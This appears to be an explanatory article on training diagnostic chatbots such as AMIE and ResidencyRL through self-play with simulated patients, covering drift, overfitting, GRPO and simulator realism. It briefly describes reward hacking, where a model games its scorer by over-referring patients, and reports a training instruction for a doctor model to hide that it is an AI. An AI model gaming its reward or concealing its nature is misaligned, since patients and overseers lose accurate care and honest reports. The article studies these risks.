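# Diagnostic chatbots trained on their own simulated conversations: how the training can go wrong and how to test for it

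## What these systems are and how training on their own conversations could fail

A diagnostic chatbot interviews a patient in ordinary written language, works out what might be wrong, and advises the patient what to do. Current ones run on large language models, which learn from huge amounts of text how to continue a document or conversation. Some developers now train these models through practice, much as medical schools train students. The model holds thousands of conversations with simulated patients, another model scores the conversations, and the developers retrain the first model on the results, then repeat the process. The leading examples are Google's AMIE, described in *Towards conversational diagnostic artificial intelligence* (Tu, Schaekermann and colleagues, 2025), and the system described in *ResidencyRL* (Liévin, Schmidgall and colleagues, 2026).

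*AMIE*, Google's plain-language account of the project (Karthikesalingam and Natarajan, 2024), calls this training a "virtuous continuous learning cycle". It may be one, but training a model on its own conversations can also reinforce its mistakes, and some medical mistakes injure people.

### What a diagnostic conversation requires

Tu and colleagues cite an estimate that doctors in some settings reach 60 to 80% of diagnoses from the patient's history alone. The doctor has to gather that history by asking questions, often starting from a vague complaint such as "my stomach hurts". Murphy and Saenz (2026), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning for Multi-Turn Clinical Agents*, divide the work into deciding what to ask, when to stop asking, and how to act.

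Each answer changes the differential diagnosis, the ranked list of conditions that could explain the complaint. A heart attack may be only fourth on the list and still determine the advice because it is so urgent, so a careful interviewer checks for red flags, the symptoms or facts that point to a dangerous condition. The advice has to cover where the patient should go, how soon, and what change should bring them back earlier. Before every reply, AMIE summarises the findings so far, updates the differential, notes what information is missing, and assesses its confidence and the urgency of the case.

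An interviewer can stop too early, settling on a diagnosis before gathering the findings that would support it. This error is called premature closure. An interviewer can also continue for too long, which wastes time and may delay treatment.

Exam questions leave out most of this difficulty because they supply all the facts at once. In *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026) gave three language models ten complete written scenarios, and the models named a relevant condition 94.9% of the time. The researchers also gave the scenarios to 1,298 members of the public. Some used one of the three models, and a control group used whatever they would normally use at home. The people with a model named a relevant condition in fewer than 34.5% of cases. Part of the drop came from people leaving out information. In 16 of the 30 conversations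 the researchers read closely, the person's first message gave only some of the necessary facts.

### Why developers simulate patients

Recorded consultations are an obvious source of training data, but they can leave out many conditions. Tu and colleagues had 98,919 transcripts of visits to more than 1,000 American clinicians over ten years, which covered only 168 conditions and reasons for a visit. Their simulated conversations covered 5,230 conditions. Rare diseases seldom appear in transcripts, and a model that hasn't been trained on conversations about a disease may not suggest it as a diagnosis.

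To protect privacy, the company that licensed the transcripts had removed identifying details, which also removed much of the information about patients' backgrounds. The remaining text was noisy, full of slang, interruptions and references that made sense only to the people in the room. The transcripts also recorded speech, with about 150 turns per visit, compared with about 21 in a simulated text chat.

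Transcripts are also fixed, and collecting more of them would not change that. If the original doctor never asked about chest pain, a model training on the transcript cannot ask and find out what the patient would have said. A simulated patient can answer the question. Because the simulation starts from a written case with a known diagnosis, software can also check immediately whether the model's diagnosis is correct.

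Medicine has long used simulation to test people. In an objective structured clinical examination, or OSCE, candidates interview patient-actors, who are trained to play patients from written cases, and examiners score the candidates using a set scheme. Developers have borrowed this format to test chatbots. Using simulation to train chatbots is more contested. Wei, Chen and colleagues (2025) argue in *Grounded in Reality* that behaviour tuned in simulation often fails with real people, and they trained their own system on real dialogues instead.

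### One round of training

In an invented example, a 52-year-old man has a burning discomfort behind his breastbone. According to the written case, it comes on when he climbs stairs, and last night it woke him. The diagnosis is unstable angina, a shortage of blood to the heart muscle that can come before a heart attack.

One language model, the simulated patient, plays the man from this text and is instructed not to volunteer details. The doctor model, which is being trained, receives only his opening line, in which he says he has had heartburn for a week and wonders what to take for it. The doctor model asks whether the heartburn gets worse after meals, and he says it sometimes does. The doctor model suggests acid reflux and recommends an antacid.

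That is premature closure. It is also under-triage, which means advising less urgent care than the patient needs.

The developers run the case again. Language models choose their words partly at random, so the second conversation goes differently. The doctor model asks what the man is doing when the discomfort starts, and he mentions the stairs. It asks whether the feeling ever comes on at rest, and he mentions the night. It then tells him to call an ambulance.

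A separate judge model then receives both transcripts and the written case, and scores each transcript against a rubric, which is a list of weighted criteria. For example, the rubric might give three points for naming a heart condition, three for the right urgency, two for asking about exertion and one for courtesy. The antacid conversation would then earn one point and the ambulance conversation nine.

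Developers can use those scores in two main ways. Supervised fine-tuning trains a model to imitate example texts, so they would discard the antacid conversation and add the other to the examples. Reinforcement learning can use both conversations. It adjusts the model's weights, the internal numbers that determine its output, to make the choices in the higher-scoring conversation more likely and those in the lower-scoring one less likely. Either method slightly changes the doctor model, and the next round starts with the new version.

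In self-play, copies of one model, or closely related models, produce the conversations. AMIE's training used a single model for every role, including patient, doctor and critic. This is convenient, but a gap in the model's knowledge of angina, for example, may appear in every role, with nothing in the training loop to expose it.

One conversation scored nine points and the other scored one, but the scores don't show what made the difference. The questions about stairs and sleep deserved the credit, but the winning conversation also included the word "ambulance". If the training cases contain many hidden emergencies, a doctor model could score highly by sending nearly everybody to hospital. Researchers call this reward hacking, which means that the training score rises without any improvement in what it was meant to measure.

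### Drift, overfitting and unsafe advice

Three failures need separate names, since a system can have any one of them without the other two.

Drift is an unintended change in behaviour over rounds of training. Liévin and colleagues report a mild case. Without a penalty for long conversations, their model began listing symptoms exhaustively instead of following up a likely explanation. Such a model might ask a woman with a twisted ankle forty questions about night sweats, foreign travel and family history before telling her to rest it. The advice is right, so this is not a safety failure, and the model would treat real and simulated patients the same way, so it is not overfitting either.

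The direction of drift is hard to predict. *Reinforcement Learning In Partially Verifiable Environments for Colon Cancer Treatment Planning* (2026) trained the same starting model with two reinforcement learning methods and tested the results on 142 new cases. One method cut the number of queries by 4.65 per case, while the other raised it by 2.22. The score for gathering information went up under both. Since the rubric penalised redundant queries, some of the reduction may be what the researchers wanted, but confirming this requires checking which questions disappeared, not just how many.

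Model collapse is a more serious kind of drift, in which models lose variety and accuracy because developers repeatedly train them on model-made data. *AI-generated data contamination erodes pathological variability and diagnostic reliability* (He, Xiang and colleagues, 2026) describes training each generation of a language model on radiology reports written by the previous one. By the fourth generation, masses, nodules and fractures had disappeared from the sample examined. The experiment used written reports rather than conversations, mixed no real data back in and used no judge. It shows that collapse can happen without such safeguards, but not that a doctor model trained on scored conversations will collapse too.

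Overfitting means doing well on the simulator, cases or judge used in training but badly on others. In the angina example, the simulated patient is asked whether his pain comes on with exertion and says yes, on the stairs. A real patient may say no because he feels a tightness that he would never call pain. A doctor model that has practised one wording on thousands of simulated patients who readily confirm their symptoms would miss the link to exertion. It could still give safe advice if it sent him to hospital whenever it could not rule out a heart problem. This weakness could be present after the first round of training, so it does not depend on drift.

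Bean and colleagues repeated their experiment with language models in place of the human participants. The simulated users named a relevant condition 60.7% of the time, far above the human figure. They also varied much less. In 26 of 30 pairings of model and scenario, all ten simulated users chose the right level of care or all ten chose the wrong one. How well they identified conditions in a given scenario was unrelated to how well real people did, which is the most serious problem for anyone hoping to use simulation as a forecast. The models in that study (GPT-4o, Llama 3 and Command R+) are now old, and nobody had trained them against these simulated users, so the experiment shows a gap between simulated and real people but not overfitting. Training, however, rewards whatever works with simulated users, and more rounds could widen the gap.

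Liévin and colleagues treat outside benchmarks as their main evidence. Their in-house test cases came from the same generator as the training cases, and the same automated rubric scored both. They therefore say that good marks on the in-house tests mainly show that the model learned to optimise its training signal.

A chatbot can give unsafe advice, meaning advice that could lead a patient to harm, even if it was never trained on its own conversations. Before any practice in simulation, the general-purpose model that Liévin and colleagues started from under-triaged 4.0% of 200 deliberately difficult cases, in which simulated patients, for example, played down their symptoms. After training, it under-triaged 4.5%, a difference well within chance. The rate of missed red flags meanwhile fell from 45.5% to 31.5%, so progress on one safety measure does not guarantee progress on another.

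In *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations*, Ramaswamy, Tyagi and colleagues (2026) tested OpenAI's consumer health tool soon after its launch in January 2026. In 33 of 64 responses to emergencies, the tool recommended seeing a doctor within 24 to 48 hours when the patient needed an emergency department. The 64 responses came from only two situations, a worsening asthma attack and diabetic ketoacidosis (a dangerous build-up of acid in the blood), so they don't show that the tool misses half of all emergencies. Asthma accounted for 28 of the 33 errors. In a supplementary test, the tool made no such error on stroke, anaphylaxis, meningitis or aortic dissection. The errors seem to occur in emergencies that a clinician recognises from the way a patient is changing. The researchers tested the tool at only one point in time, so their result is not evidence for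 or against drift.

The systematic review *Patient safety and health equity of AI-enabled triage tools in primary care* found under-triage rates from 2% to 17.2% in earlier studies. The studies defined under-triage differently, and none attributed a serious adverse event to the AI.

These failures can occur together. Murphy and Saenz trained a model on artificial clinical tasks and rewarded it only for the final action. Its average score often rose even though it asked too few questions, sometimes only one, and failed in rare high-risk cases. Drift caused the unsafe advice there, and the average score hid both problems. Distinguishing the failures is still useful because each needs its own test. Testers can detect drift by comparing successive versions on the same cases, but to find overfitting they have to change the patients, the cases or the judge. Both tests can miss unsafe advice, so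 testers also have to compare what the model does in dangerous cases with what competent doctors would do.

### Three kinds of self-improvement

People also use "self-improving" for quite different arrangements. In the one described so far, developers train the doctor model in simulation, which changes its weights, then freeze a version that testers can examine before any patient uses it.

Other systems leave the model's weights alone and change its prompts, memory, tools or control logic. Zhu, Tian and colleagues (2026) draw this distinction in *The Path to Self-Evolving Clinical Systems*. In *EvoClinician*, a system built by He, Liu and colleagues (2026), one component grades every question and test after a case, and another rewrites the standing instructions for the next case. A useful question can become a rule, such as always asking a patient with a scalp lump whether it has been there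 since birth. *Experience Makes Skillful* (2026) describes a similar method for use after deployment, with a growing store of reusable skills. A bad rule could affect the next patient, but because it is written in plain words, a person can read it and delete it, which nobody can do with a change spread across billions of weights.

Wei and colleagues, at Alibaba, come closest to training a chatbot on live patients. They trained a model on 1,600 real dialogues between pharmacists and patients and launched it in a large online health service. Their scoring relies on small sets of examples that people have checked, and staff can update those sets when they see the model making mistakes in use. The model still does not retrain itself after each consultation. Zhu and colleagues point out that if a chatbot did this, the system treating patients would no longer be the one that was validated.

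What follows is mainly about training in simulation before release. Such training avoids that difficulty only while the released version stays fixed, because each further round of training produces a new, untested version.

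## Setting up the training loop

AMIE learns by imitating conversations that it has rewritten after criticism, while ResidencyRL uses reinforcement learning and compares several attempts at each case. The two training loops can therefore pass on different mistakes.

### AMIE's two loops

AMIE started as PaLM 2, a general-purpose Google model. For the first round of fine-tuning, Tu and colleagues used only existing material. The largest part was 89,027 of the transcripts of American clinic visits. They added 11,450 multiple-choice questions in the style of the American medical licensing exam, experts' long answers to 64 health questions, and 65 clinician-written summaries of hospital notes. From the second round onwards, the training data also included simulated conversations.

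Those conversations come from the inner loop. *Towards Conversational Diagnostic AI* (Tu, Palepu and colleagues, 2024), the preprint of the same work, prints the instructions for each role. As the patient, AMIE receives a written case and must answer honestly. As the doctor, it knows nothing about the patient in advance and may ask at most two questions at a time. As the moderator, it reads the dialogue so far and decides whether the conversation has ended, answering yes or no.

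Once the simulated conversation has ended, AMIE takes a fourth role as critic. The critic receives the correct diagnosis and comments on the doctor's replies using four criteria. The doctor should be empathetic and concise, avoid repeating questions, and ask enough to identify at least two likely diagnoses, then narrow them down towards the true one. The replies should also be accurate and natural, and should not reveal that the doctor is an AI chatbot. A product for patients should not copy the instruction to hide that the doctor is an AI.

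The doctor then restarts the consultation with the same patient, with the earlier attempt and the critic's comments added to its input. In the angina example, the critic might note that the doctor never asked about exertion, and the next attempt would include the question. AMIE goes through this cycle of criticism and revision twice before the conversation enters the training set.

Giving the critic the diagnosis makes its comments more useful, but it can also teach the model to guess. During fine-tuning, AMIE learns to produce the doctor's next reply from the conversation up to that point, without the comment that prompted the reply. This does no harm when the reply is a question any careful doctor would ask, such as asking a man with heartburn about exertion. But if the critic steers the doctor towards a rare disease that nothing in the conversation has yet suggested, AMIE learns to imitate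 a guess. Developers could check for this by giving clinicians the revised conversations without the diagnosis and asking whether each question follows from what the patient has said.

The outer loop collects the revised conversations for the next round of fine-tuning. In each round, AMIE generates four conversations for each of 613 common conditions and two for each of 4,617 less common ones, for a total of 11,686 conversations on 5,230 conditions. Fine-tuning uses only about three doctor turns and three patient turns sampled from each conversation, so each round gives AMIE roughly 70,000 simulated turns to imitate.

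Half of those turns belong to the patient, so the simulated patient changes each round along with the doctor. The two could adapt to each other. If the patient's answers became tidier, the doctor could come to depend on tidy answers, and their conversations would look better every round. A fixed patient model cannot drift in this way, but the doctor can still adapt to how it answers.

The procedure that Tu and colleagues describe uses a critic to improve the simulated conversations, but it has no final step for discarding those that still end in the wrong diagnosis after two revisions. Such a step would be easy to add, since every simulated case comes with a known diagnosis.

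Tu and colleagues started the first round of fine-tuning from the base model, PaLM 2, and added simulated conversations in later rounds. They leave out one important detail, whether each later round started again from PaLM 2 or continued from the previous version of AMIE.

### ResidencyRL's repeated attempts

ResidencyRL uses online reinforcement learning, meaning that each update uses conversations from the current version of the doctor model. Liévin and colleagues started from Gemini 3.5 Flash, a Google model that could already hold a medical conversation. They generated 49,870 ordinary telehealth cases, 5,000 cases in which the patient withholds an important fact unless asked, and 2,583 in which the patient's behavior invites unsafe advice.

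The training mixture over-represents some kinds of case and under-represents others. Cases with a withheld fact make up about 9% of the collection but 15% of the mixture, while safety cases make up 4.5% of the collection but only 2% of the mixture. A developer could therefore give the model more practice on safety cases by raising their share of the training mixture, without writing new ones.

For each case in a batch, the doctor model holds several separate conversations with the simulated patient. Each can run to 60 turns, and the model can also make up to eight calls to software tools to submit its diagnosis, the urgency, a treatment plan and clinical notes. Gemini 3.1 Pro then grades the transcript and the documents, producing a single score between −3 and 3. The training software updates the doctor model and moves on to the next batch.

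Different skills improved at different speeds. The score for clinical notes reached its ceiling almost at once. The score for taking a complete history climbed steeply for about 75 updates and then flattened, while communication was still improving slowly when training ended. No single stopping point suits all the skills, so when developers stop training affects the model's balance of skills.

### How GRPO turns scores into updates

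Developers can learn little from a score of 2 out of 3 unless they know whether the case was easy. Older reinforcement learning methods often train a second model to predict how well the first will do, then reward the first model for beating the prediction. *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced group relative policy optimization (GRPO) for mathematical reasoning. GRPO compares each attempt with the other attempts at the same problem, so it doesn't need the second model.

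The result of the comparison is called the advantage. *Reasoning through Exploration* (2025) gives the formula for a group of scores *r*₁, *r*₂ and so on:

*Aᵢ* = (*rᵢ* − mean of the group's scores) ÷ standard deviation of the group's scores

The standard deviation measures how spread out the scores are. Suppose the doctor model attempts the angina case four times, and the judge scores each attempt with the nine-point rubric from the earlier example.

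| Attempt | Score | Difference from mean | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asks about exertion, names a heart condition, sends for an ambulance | 9 | +4 | +1.26 |
| Names a heart condition and sends for an ambulance without asking about exertion | 7 | +2 | +0.63 |
| Asks about exertion, then recommends an antacid | 3 | −2 | −0.63 |
| Recommends an antacid without asking about exertion | 1 | −4 | −1.26 |

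The mean is 5. The squared differences from the mean are 16, 4, 4 and 16, which average 10, so the standard deviation is the square root of 10, or about 3.16. Dividing each difference by 3.16 gives the advantages.

The update makes the first two conversations more likely and the last two less likely. When only the whole conversation is scored, every word in it gets the same advantage. The update therefore discourages the right question in the third attempt along with the bad advice, and encourages skipping that question, as the second attempt did. Over many attempts these errors should average out, because asking about exertion earns two points and usually helps with the diagnosis. A question that matters in only one case in a thousand has far fewer chances to raise the score.

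Dividing by the standard deviation makes the advantages larger when the scores in a group are close together, as the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) points out. Suppose the doctor model has improved, and four new attempts score 9, 9, 9 and 8, with the last losing a point for lack of courtesy. Its advantage is −1.73, so the update pushes harder against a brusque conversation that saved the patient than it did against the earlier one that sent him away with an antacid.

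The model also can't learn from a mistake that occurs in every attempt. If all four conversations end with an antacid and score 1, every score equals the mean, so the scores don't change the model. This is a serious limitation for a medical system, because the model most needs correcting on the emergencies it always misses. More attempts per case make it more likely that at least one will succeed, and according to the textbook, developers often run GRPO with many more samples per problem than older methods use. Here, each extra sample requires generating a whole consultation, including the patient's replies, and grading it.

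GRPO limits how far the model can move in one update. If the developers set this limit at 20%, then once a word in a successful conversation is 20% more probable than when the model produced it, raising its probability further brings no gain. The standard method also applies a penalty that grows as the model's word choices move away from those of a fixed reference model. Both slow drift, but both apply to good and bad changes alike, so a strong penalty would also hold back the improvements that the developers want.

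### Other systems

Several other groups have trained doctor models with reinforcement learning. *DOCTOR-R1* (Lai, Liu and colleagues, 2025) trained a small open model on 100,000 simulated dialogues. *Real-World Doctor Agent with Proactive Consultation through Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Feng, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes DoctorAgent-RL, which first imitates 1,000 dialogues and then practises with a simulated patient. *Baichuan-M2* (2025) and *Baichuan-M3* (2026) describe two larger systems that the Chinese company Baichuan has released.

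| System | Length of conversation in training | What is trained | Source of the score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doctor-R1 (Lai and colleagues) | At most 10 turns | Qwen3-8B, on every reply and on the final diagnosis | Another copy of Qwen3-8B |
| DoctorAgent-RL (Feng and colleagues) | At most 10 turns, with a limit that varies at random | Qwen2.5-7B, by imitation and then GRPO | An evaluator that scores the diagnosis, how informative the patient's answers are, and the form of the questions |
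| *Baichuan-M2* | One fragment of a conversation at a time | A 32-billion-parameter model, by imitation and then several stages of reinforcement learning | Rubrics that a second trained model writes for each situation |
| *Baichuan-M3* | About 21 turns on average, in four stages | Separate skills, which the developers then combine in one model | Rubrics and a check of facts |

The lengths come from a comparison by Liévin and colleagues, who use it to argue that ResidencyRL is the first of these systems to train on the complete consultation. They have an interest in the comparison, but the distinction is real. Training on fragments makes it easier to tell which reply earned the score, but a model that sees only part of a conversation gets no direct practice in deciding when it has asked enough. Baichuan-M3's four stages (inquiry, differential diagnosis, laboratory tests and final diagnosis)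 cover more of the consultation, but each stage has its own reward, so a question that proves useful two stages later may get little credit.

Doctor-R1 addresses the credit assignment problem by scoring every reply as well as the outcome. An unsafe reply gets the lowest possible score, whatever its other merits. The drawback is that the judge has to assess a question before anyone knows what it will lead to.

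Several of these systems use GRPO, but they don't all use the same version. *Baichuan-M2* uses a modified one, and Lai and colleagues write theirs as a contrast between one chosen reply and a group of rejected ones, which differs from the formula above.

### Gaining experience without retraining

Agent Hospital, which Li and colleagues introduced in 2024, does not update its language models' weights. Its simulated residents fall ill and visit doctors played by these models. Zhu and colleagues describe the doctors as gathering diagnostic experience over thousands of consultations. *Towards Open Complex Human-AI Agents Collaboration Systems* (2025) explains that the system keeps a library of checked medical records. It also derives written principles from its errors and stores those that pass a check. When a new patient arrives, the system retrieves the most similar records and principles and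 places them in the prompt as examples.

Liévin and colleagues tested a simpler version of this idea. They placed five complete consultations in the untrained Gemini model's prompt without changing its weights. Its scores fell when the examples were its own best conversations, including a drop from 0.864 to 0.808 for diagnosis. When the examples came from the best conversations of the whole training run, its score for completeness of history-taking rose from 0.401 to 0.521. The model trained with reinforcement learning reached 0.622 and also scored highest on the other three measures.

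This suggests that retraining achieves something that a handful of examples cannot. A memory that retrieves similar cases, as Agent Hospital's does, might still work as well as retraining, because the model in this test saw the same five conversations whatever the patient's complaint. As in the other in-house tests, the responses were scored with the rubric used in training, which favoured the trained model.

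Developers can combine the two approaches. Doctor-R1 updates its weights and keeps a store of high-scoring exchanges, from which it retrieves two before each reply. When Lai and colleagues removed the store, the system's score fell from 36.29 to 31.69 on HealthBench, an OpenAI benchmark that grades answers in health conversations against rubrics. Testers have to treat the store as part of the version under test, because changing it can change the advice even if the weights stay the same.

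### Imitation or reinforcement

Lai and colleagues compared training methods on the same benchmark. The base model scored 25.13, a version trained by imitation 29.54, a version trained with an older reinforcement learning method 33.23, and the full system with GRPO 36.29. Without its store of past exchanges, the GRPO version was only about two points ahead of imitation, so reinforcement learning alone does not explain the full system's lead.

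The experiment by Feng and colleagues gives a better idea of what each method contributes. Leaving out imitation lowered their system's average score by 5.5% and produced the shortest conversations, because the model could ask useful questions but asked too few. Leaving out reinforcement lowered the score by 6.5% and produced the longest conversations, in which the model worked through memorised sequences of questions. Imitation seems to teach the model to conduct an interview, while reinforcement seems to teach it to choose questions based on the answers.

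Imitation first and reinforcement second is therefore a sensible default, at least for small models. ResidencyRL could start with reinforcement because Gemini 3.5 Flash could already conduct an interview. But reinforcement depends more on the judge, because a model trained to get high scores is prone to reward hacking, while one trained to imitate good conversations is unlikely to produce anything stranger than its examples. Liévin and colleagues acknowledge that a medical reward is more open to hacking than a reward in mathematics or programming, where software can check the answer. They also note that their training run was short, so it cannot show how well the reward would work over a much longer one.

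### Restarting or continuing

If each round of fine-tuning starts from the base model, the new version does not inherit the previous version's weights. If training continues from the previous version, every earlier change persists unless later training undoes it. Restarting is therefore more cautious and makes faults easier to trace. If the fourth version stops asking about medication, for example, developers can remove the suspect conversations and train that version again.

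Even after a restart, the previous version's blind spots reach the next version in AMIE's loop, because the previous version produces all the simulated conversations in the training data.

In online reinforcement learning, each update starts from the weights that the last one produced. If something goes wrong, the practical alternative to restarting is to go back to an earlier copy of the model. This requires saving copies at regular intervals and testing them often enough to know which was the last good one.

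### How much real data to keep

AMIE's fine-tuning mixture includes the real transcripts in every round. If a round uses all of them and only the simulated conversations generated for that round, real conversations outnumber simulated ones by more than seven to one. But the transcripts don't cover most of the simulated conditions, so the model may have only simulated conversations to learn from for those. Adding transcripts about conditions that are already covered, such as diabetes and asthma, would not fix this.

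Real data can enter a loop in other ways. Baichuan-M2's simulated patients draw their medical facts from the de-identified records of real patients. For the imitation stage of Doctor-R1, Lai and colleagues took real dialogues and had another language model add the reasoning behind the doctor's questions. ResidencyRL's training mixture contains no real consultations. Its cases draw on population statistics and a public dataset of diseases and symptoms, but a language model writes each one.

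A builder with a limited supply of real conversations should prioritize those about rare and dangerous conditions, because the simulator's errors there are harder to notice and do more harm. Some real conversations should also be kept out of training, since one that the model has already imitated reveals little about whether the model has drifted. Tu and colleagues held out 9,892 of their transcripts.

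### How far the roles should share a model family

In ResidencyRL, Gemini 3.1 Pro writes the cases, checks them for medical errors and judges the conversations. Gemini 3.5 Flash plays the patient, and the doctor also starts as Gemini 3.5 Flash and is then trained. Doctor-R1 uses three copies of Qwen3-8B as doctor, patient and judge. AMIE uses a single model for every role.

Suppose a model family wrongly treats pain that wakes a patient at night as evidence against a heart problem. The case writer leaves night pain out of its angina cases, and the checker approves them. When another patient reports night pain, the doctor model rules out angina, and the judge gives it full marks for reasoning. Every score in the loop can rise while the error remains. Liévin and colleagues write that outside clinical evidence is needed to stop such a system from settling into "shared blind spots".

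ResidencyRL hides the rubric, the doctor model's reasoning and its submitted diagnosis from the simulated patient, so the patient cannot help by confirming what the doctor already suspects. This prevents information from leaking between roles, but it does not correct a false belief that all the roles share.

Using different model families would not remove every bias either. Liévin and colleagues found that an automated judge tended to score the trained model higher even when clinicians did not prefer it. They think this is because they had trained the model against similar automated scores. A judge from another company could show the same bias if developers trained a model against it for long enough.

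The judge is the easiest role to check from outside. Developers can save the conversations from training and have a model from another family score them again, without running any new consultations. Where the two judges disagree, clinicians can read the transcript and decide which score is right. Clinicians should also read a random sample of the conversations on which the judges agree, because models from different companies learn from much of the same medical text and may make the same mistakes.

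## Writing the cases and simulating the patients

A doctor model that trains in simulation learns only from the patients its developers give it, so more rounds of training cannot make up for a disease that no case contains or a kind of answer that no simulated patient gives. Liévin and colleagues describe each step in producing ResidencyRL's cases and print one case in full, so readers can see where the process can go wrong.

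### From random draws to a written case

The software first creates a patient. It draws an age from a distribution fitted to American survey data on telehealth use, an ethnicity and a matching first name from census figures, and a city weighted by population. It also draws scores for the Big Five, a standard set of personality traits. A patient who scores high on neuroticism exaggerates symptoms, and one who scores low on agreeableness challenges the doctor. An effort score from 1 to 5 sets how fully the patient answers, from single words to an organised story. All the patients live in the United States and speak English.

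Next, the software draws a reason for the visit from a list of 81. The list includes shortness of breath, abdominal pain, nail fungus, travel advice and six kinds of prescription refill, but not chest pain. The man with angina from the earlier example could still appear, because he thinks he has acid reflux, which is on the list. A patient who opens with "my chest hurts" would probably have to come from the much smaller set of safety cases.

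Gemini 3.1 Pro then writes the case, including the complaint, the medical history, the medications, the correct diagnosis and a ranked list of alternatives. It chooses the symptoms a patient has and lacks using DDXPlus, a public dataset that links diseases to their typical findings. This limits how much it makes up. A complexity setting controls the difficulty. At level 1 the patient has only a textbook illness, while at level 5 the patient might have a rare disease that looks like a harmless one, four other conditions and an unreliable memory.

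A separate call to Gemini 3.1 Pro checks whether the case is consistent, realistic and complete, whether the diagnosis fits the patient's age and background, and whether the list of alternatives is sensible. It then accepts, corrects or rejects the case.

The last step removes near-duplicates. The software compares patient summaries by the three-letter sequences they share, giving more weight to unusual ones, and drops a case when its similarity to another exceeds 0.9 on a scale from 0 to 1. This removes copied text, but two angina cases described in different words both remain. The filter may also discard useful cases, because two summaries that differ only in the name of a drug get a very high similarity score even though the drug can change the diagnosis. Developers who want such matched pairs should add them after filtering.

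Liévin and colleagues then add the safety cases and the cases with a withheld fact. The withheld fact determines the diagnosis. It may be a detail of the patient's way of life, the exact name of a drug, the character of a symptom (such as a headache that peaked within seconds) or an exposure (such as travel to a region with malaria). Each case file lists the likely diagnoses with and without the fact.

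The safety cases cover nine kinds of problem, including emergencies that the patient plays down, signs of abuse and requests for unsafe prescriptions. These patients can be hostile or deceptive, at one of three levels. A first-level patient gives in after one direct question. A third-level patient keeps up the deception over several turns, and the doctor model has to be persistent and kind to get the truth.

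### The patient with swollen lips

The printed example is a 33-year-old office administrator called Wendi, whose lips began to swell late the previous night. She is polite and says very little. Two weeks earlier she started taking lisinopril, a common blood pressure drug that can cause angioedema, a swelling that may spread to the airway. Her case file includes an instruction for the simulator to withhold the drug's name unless the doctor asks for it specifically. If the doctor asks only what medicines she takes, she should answer "a blood pressure pill".

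The doctor model first asks about Wendi's breathing, tongue and throat, which are fine. Later it asks about prescription drugs, and she gives the vague answer, "a blood pressure pill". When it asks for the exact name, she says lisinopril. The doctor model submits the correct diagnosis, marks the case as an emergency and recommends stopping the drug. If it had accepted the vague answer, an ordinary allergic reaction would have seemed a reasonable explanation, and Wendi might have kept taking the drug.

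This is a useful exercise because asking for the exact name of a medicine is a good habit with any patient. But it is easier than questioning a real patient, because Wendi gives the name and the start date as soon as the doctor model asks the right question. A real patient might not remember either, or might name a drug she stopped taking last year.

The example also contains some small faults. According to the case file, Wendi is consulting the doctor for high blood pressure. This contradicts her complaint, and the automated check evidently didn't catch it. The file lists one or two drinks at weekends, but when the doctor model asks about smoking, alcohol and drugs, she says no. The simulator is instructed to answer only the first question when the doctor asks several at once. It usually does so here, but it answers both when the doctor model asks for the drug's name and how long she has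 taken it.

None of this affects Wendi's diagnosis. In another case, though, a false "no" about alcohol could hide the cause of the illness, and the training would then penalize the doctor model for relying on the patient's answer. The simulator checks each draft reply against eleven known kinds of error, including physical inconsistency and excessive helpfulness, but this check did not catch the alcohol answer.

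### How case frequencies can mislead

Each of the 81 complaints has the same share of the ordinary cases, about 1.2%, so nail fungus comes up as often as a cough. Liévin and colleagues chose this split to give the model enough practice on less common complaints where a mistake would be serious. AMIE's simulated conversations are nearly as even, with a common condition getting only twice as many as a less common one. In a real clinic, the common condition could come up a hundred times as often or more.

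Training at these rates could skew a doctor model's estimates of how likely each disease is. Doctors express the strength of a finding as a likelihood ratio, which is how many times more common the finding is in people with a disease than in people without it. A finding that occurs in 80% of people with a disease and 4% of people without it has a likelihood ratio of 20. Suppose this disease accounts for one in 81 training cases but only one in 1,000 real patients.

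| | Training cases | Real patients |
|---|---|---|
| Number of patients | 8,100 | 100,000 |
| Have the disease | 100 | 100 |
| Have the disease and the finding | 80 | 80 |
| Have the finding without the disease | 320 | 3,996 |
| Chance of the disease, given the finding | 80 ÷ 400 = 20% | 80 ÷ 4,076 = about 2% |

The finding is equally informative in both columns, and only the starting share differs. A doctor model that learned how common diseases are from the training cases would estimate that one in five patients with the finding had the disease, when the true figure is about one in fifty. If the disease is dangerous, the model might send many healthy people to hospital. It could also underestimate the chance of common illnesses, because they make up too small a share of the training cases.

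The 1.2% figure applies to complaints. Gemini 3.1 Pro fills in the diagnosis when it writes the case, so the share of cases with any particular disease could be much higher or lower. Developers have to count the finished cases to know that share.

Developers must test whether a model learns these frequencies at all. Gemini's earlier training had already included a great deal about which diseases are common, and a short period of reinforcement learning may not change what it learned. But the reinforcement learning rewards correct diagnoses on the training cases, so a model that learned their frequencies would score slightly better. A simple test is to give the model the same short case descriptions before and after training and ask for the probability of each diagnosis. Another test, which takes more computing, is to train two copies, one on equal shares and one on shares taken from clinic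 records, and compare them. Testers should also run the finished model on a realistic mix of cases and count the unnecessary referrals, which a test set with equal shares could hide.

### How simulated users differ from people

Even when a case is perfectly written, a language model has to play the patient, and language models don't behave like typical patients. The most detailed comparison of simulated and real users comes from customer service. Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, took 165 airline and shopping tasks from an existing benchmark in which a language model plays the customer. They ran the tasks with 31 simulators and with 451 people playing the customers, three people to each task. The customer service agent was the same model throughout.

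They compared four kinds of user behaviour: style, how much information users gave at once, how users handled uncertainty, and how users reacted when things went wrong. They also compared how often the agent succeeded and how users rated it. Some of the differences were large.

| Measure | People | Simulated users |
|---|---|---|
| Short messages | 29.0% | 1.0% (GPT-4o) |
| Polite messages | 15.3% | 49.0% (GPT-4o) |
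| Identifying details per message, such as order numbers | 2.6 | 4.8 (UserLM-8b) |
| Messages expressing uncertainty | 7.3% | 14.6% (GPT-4o), 3.0% (UserLM-8b) |
| Tasks the agent completed | 63.6% | Up to 77.8% |

The best simulator had an average score of 76.0 out of 100, while separate groups of people scored 92.7 when compared with each other. UserLM-8b, which its developers had trained to imitate users, did worse than most of the general models. More capable models were not reliably better simulators, so developers can't count on the next generation of models to close the gap. When Zhou and colleagues rewrote one simulator's instructions to correct the differences they had found, some behaviours became more human, but the overall score fell from 70.9 to 64.6.

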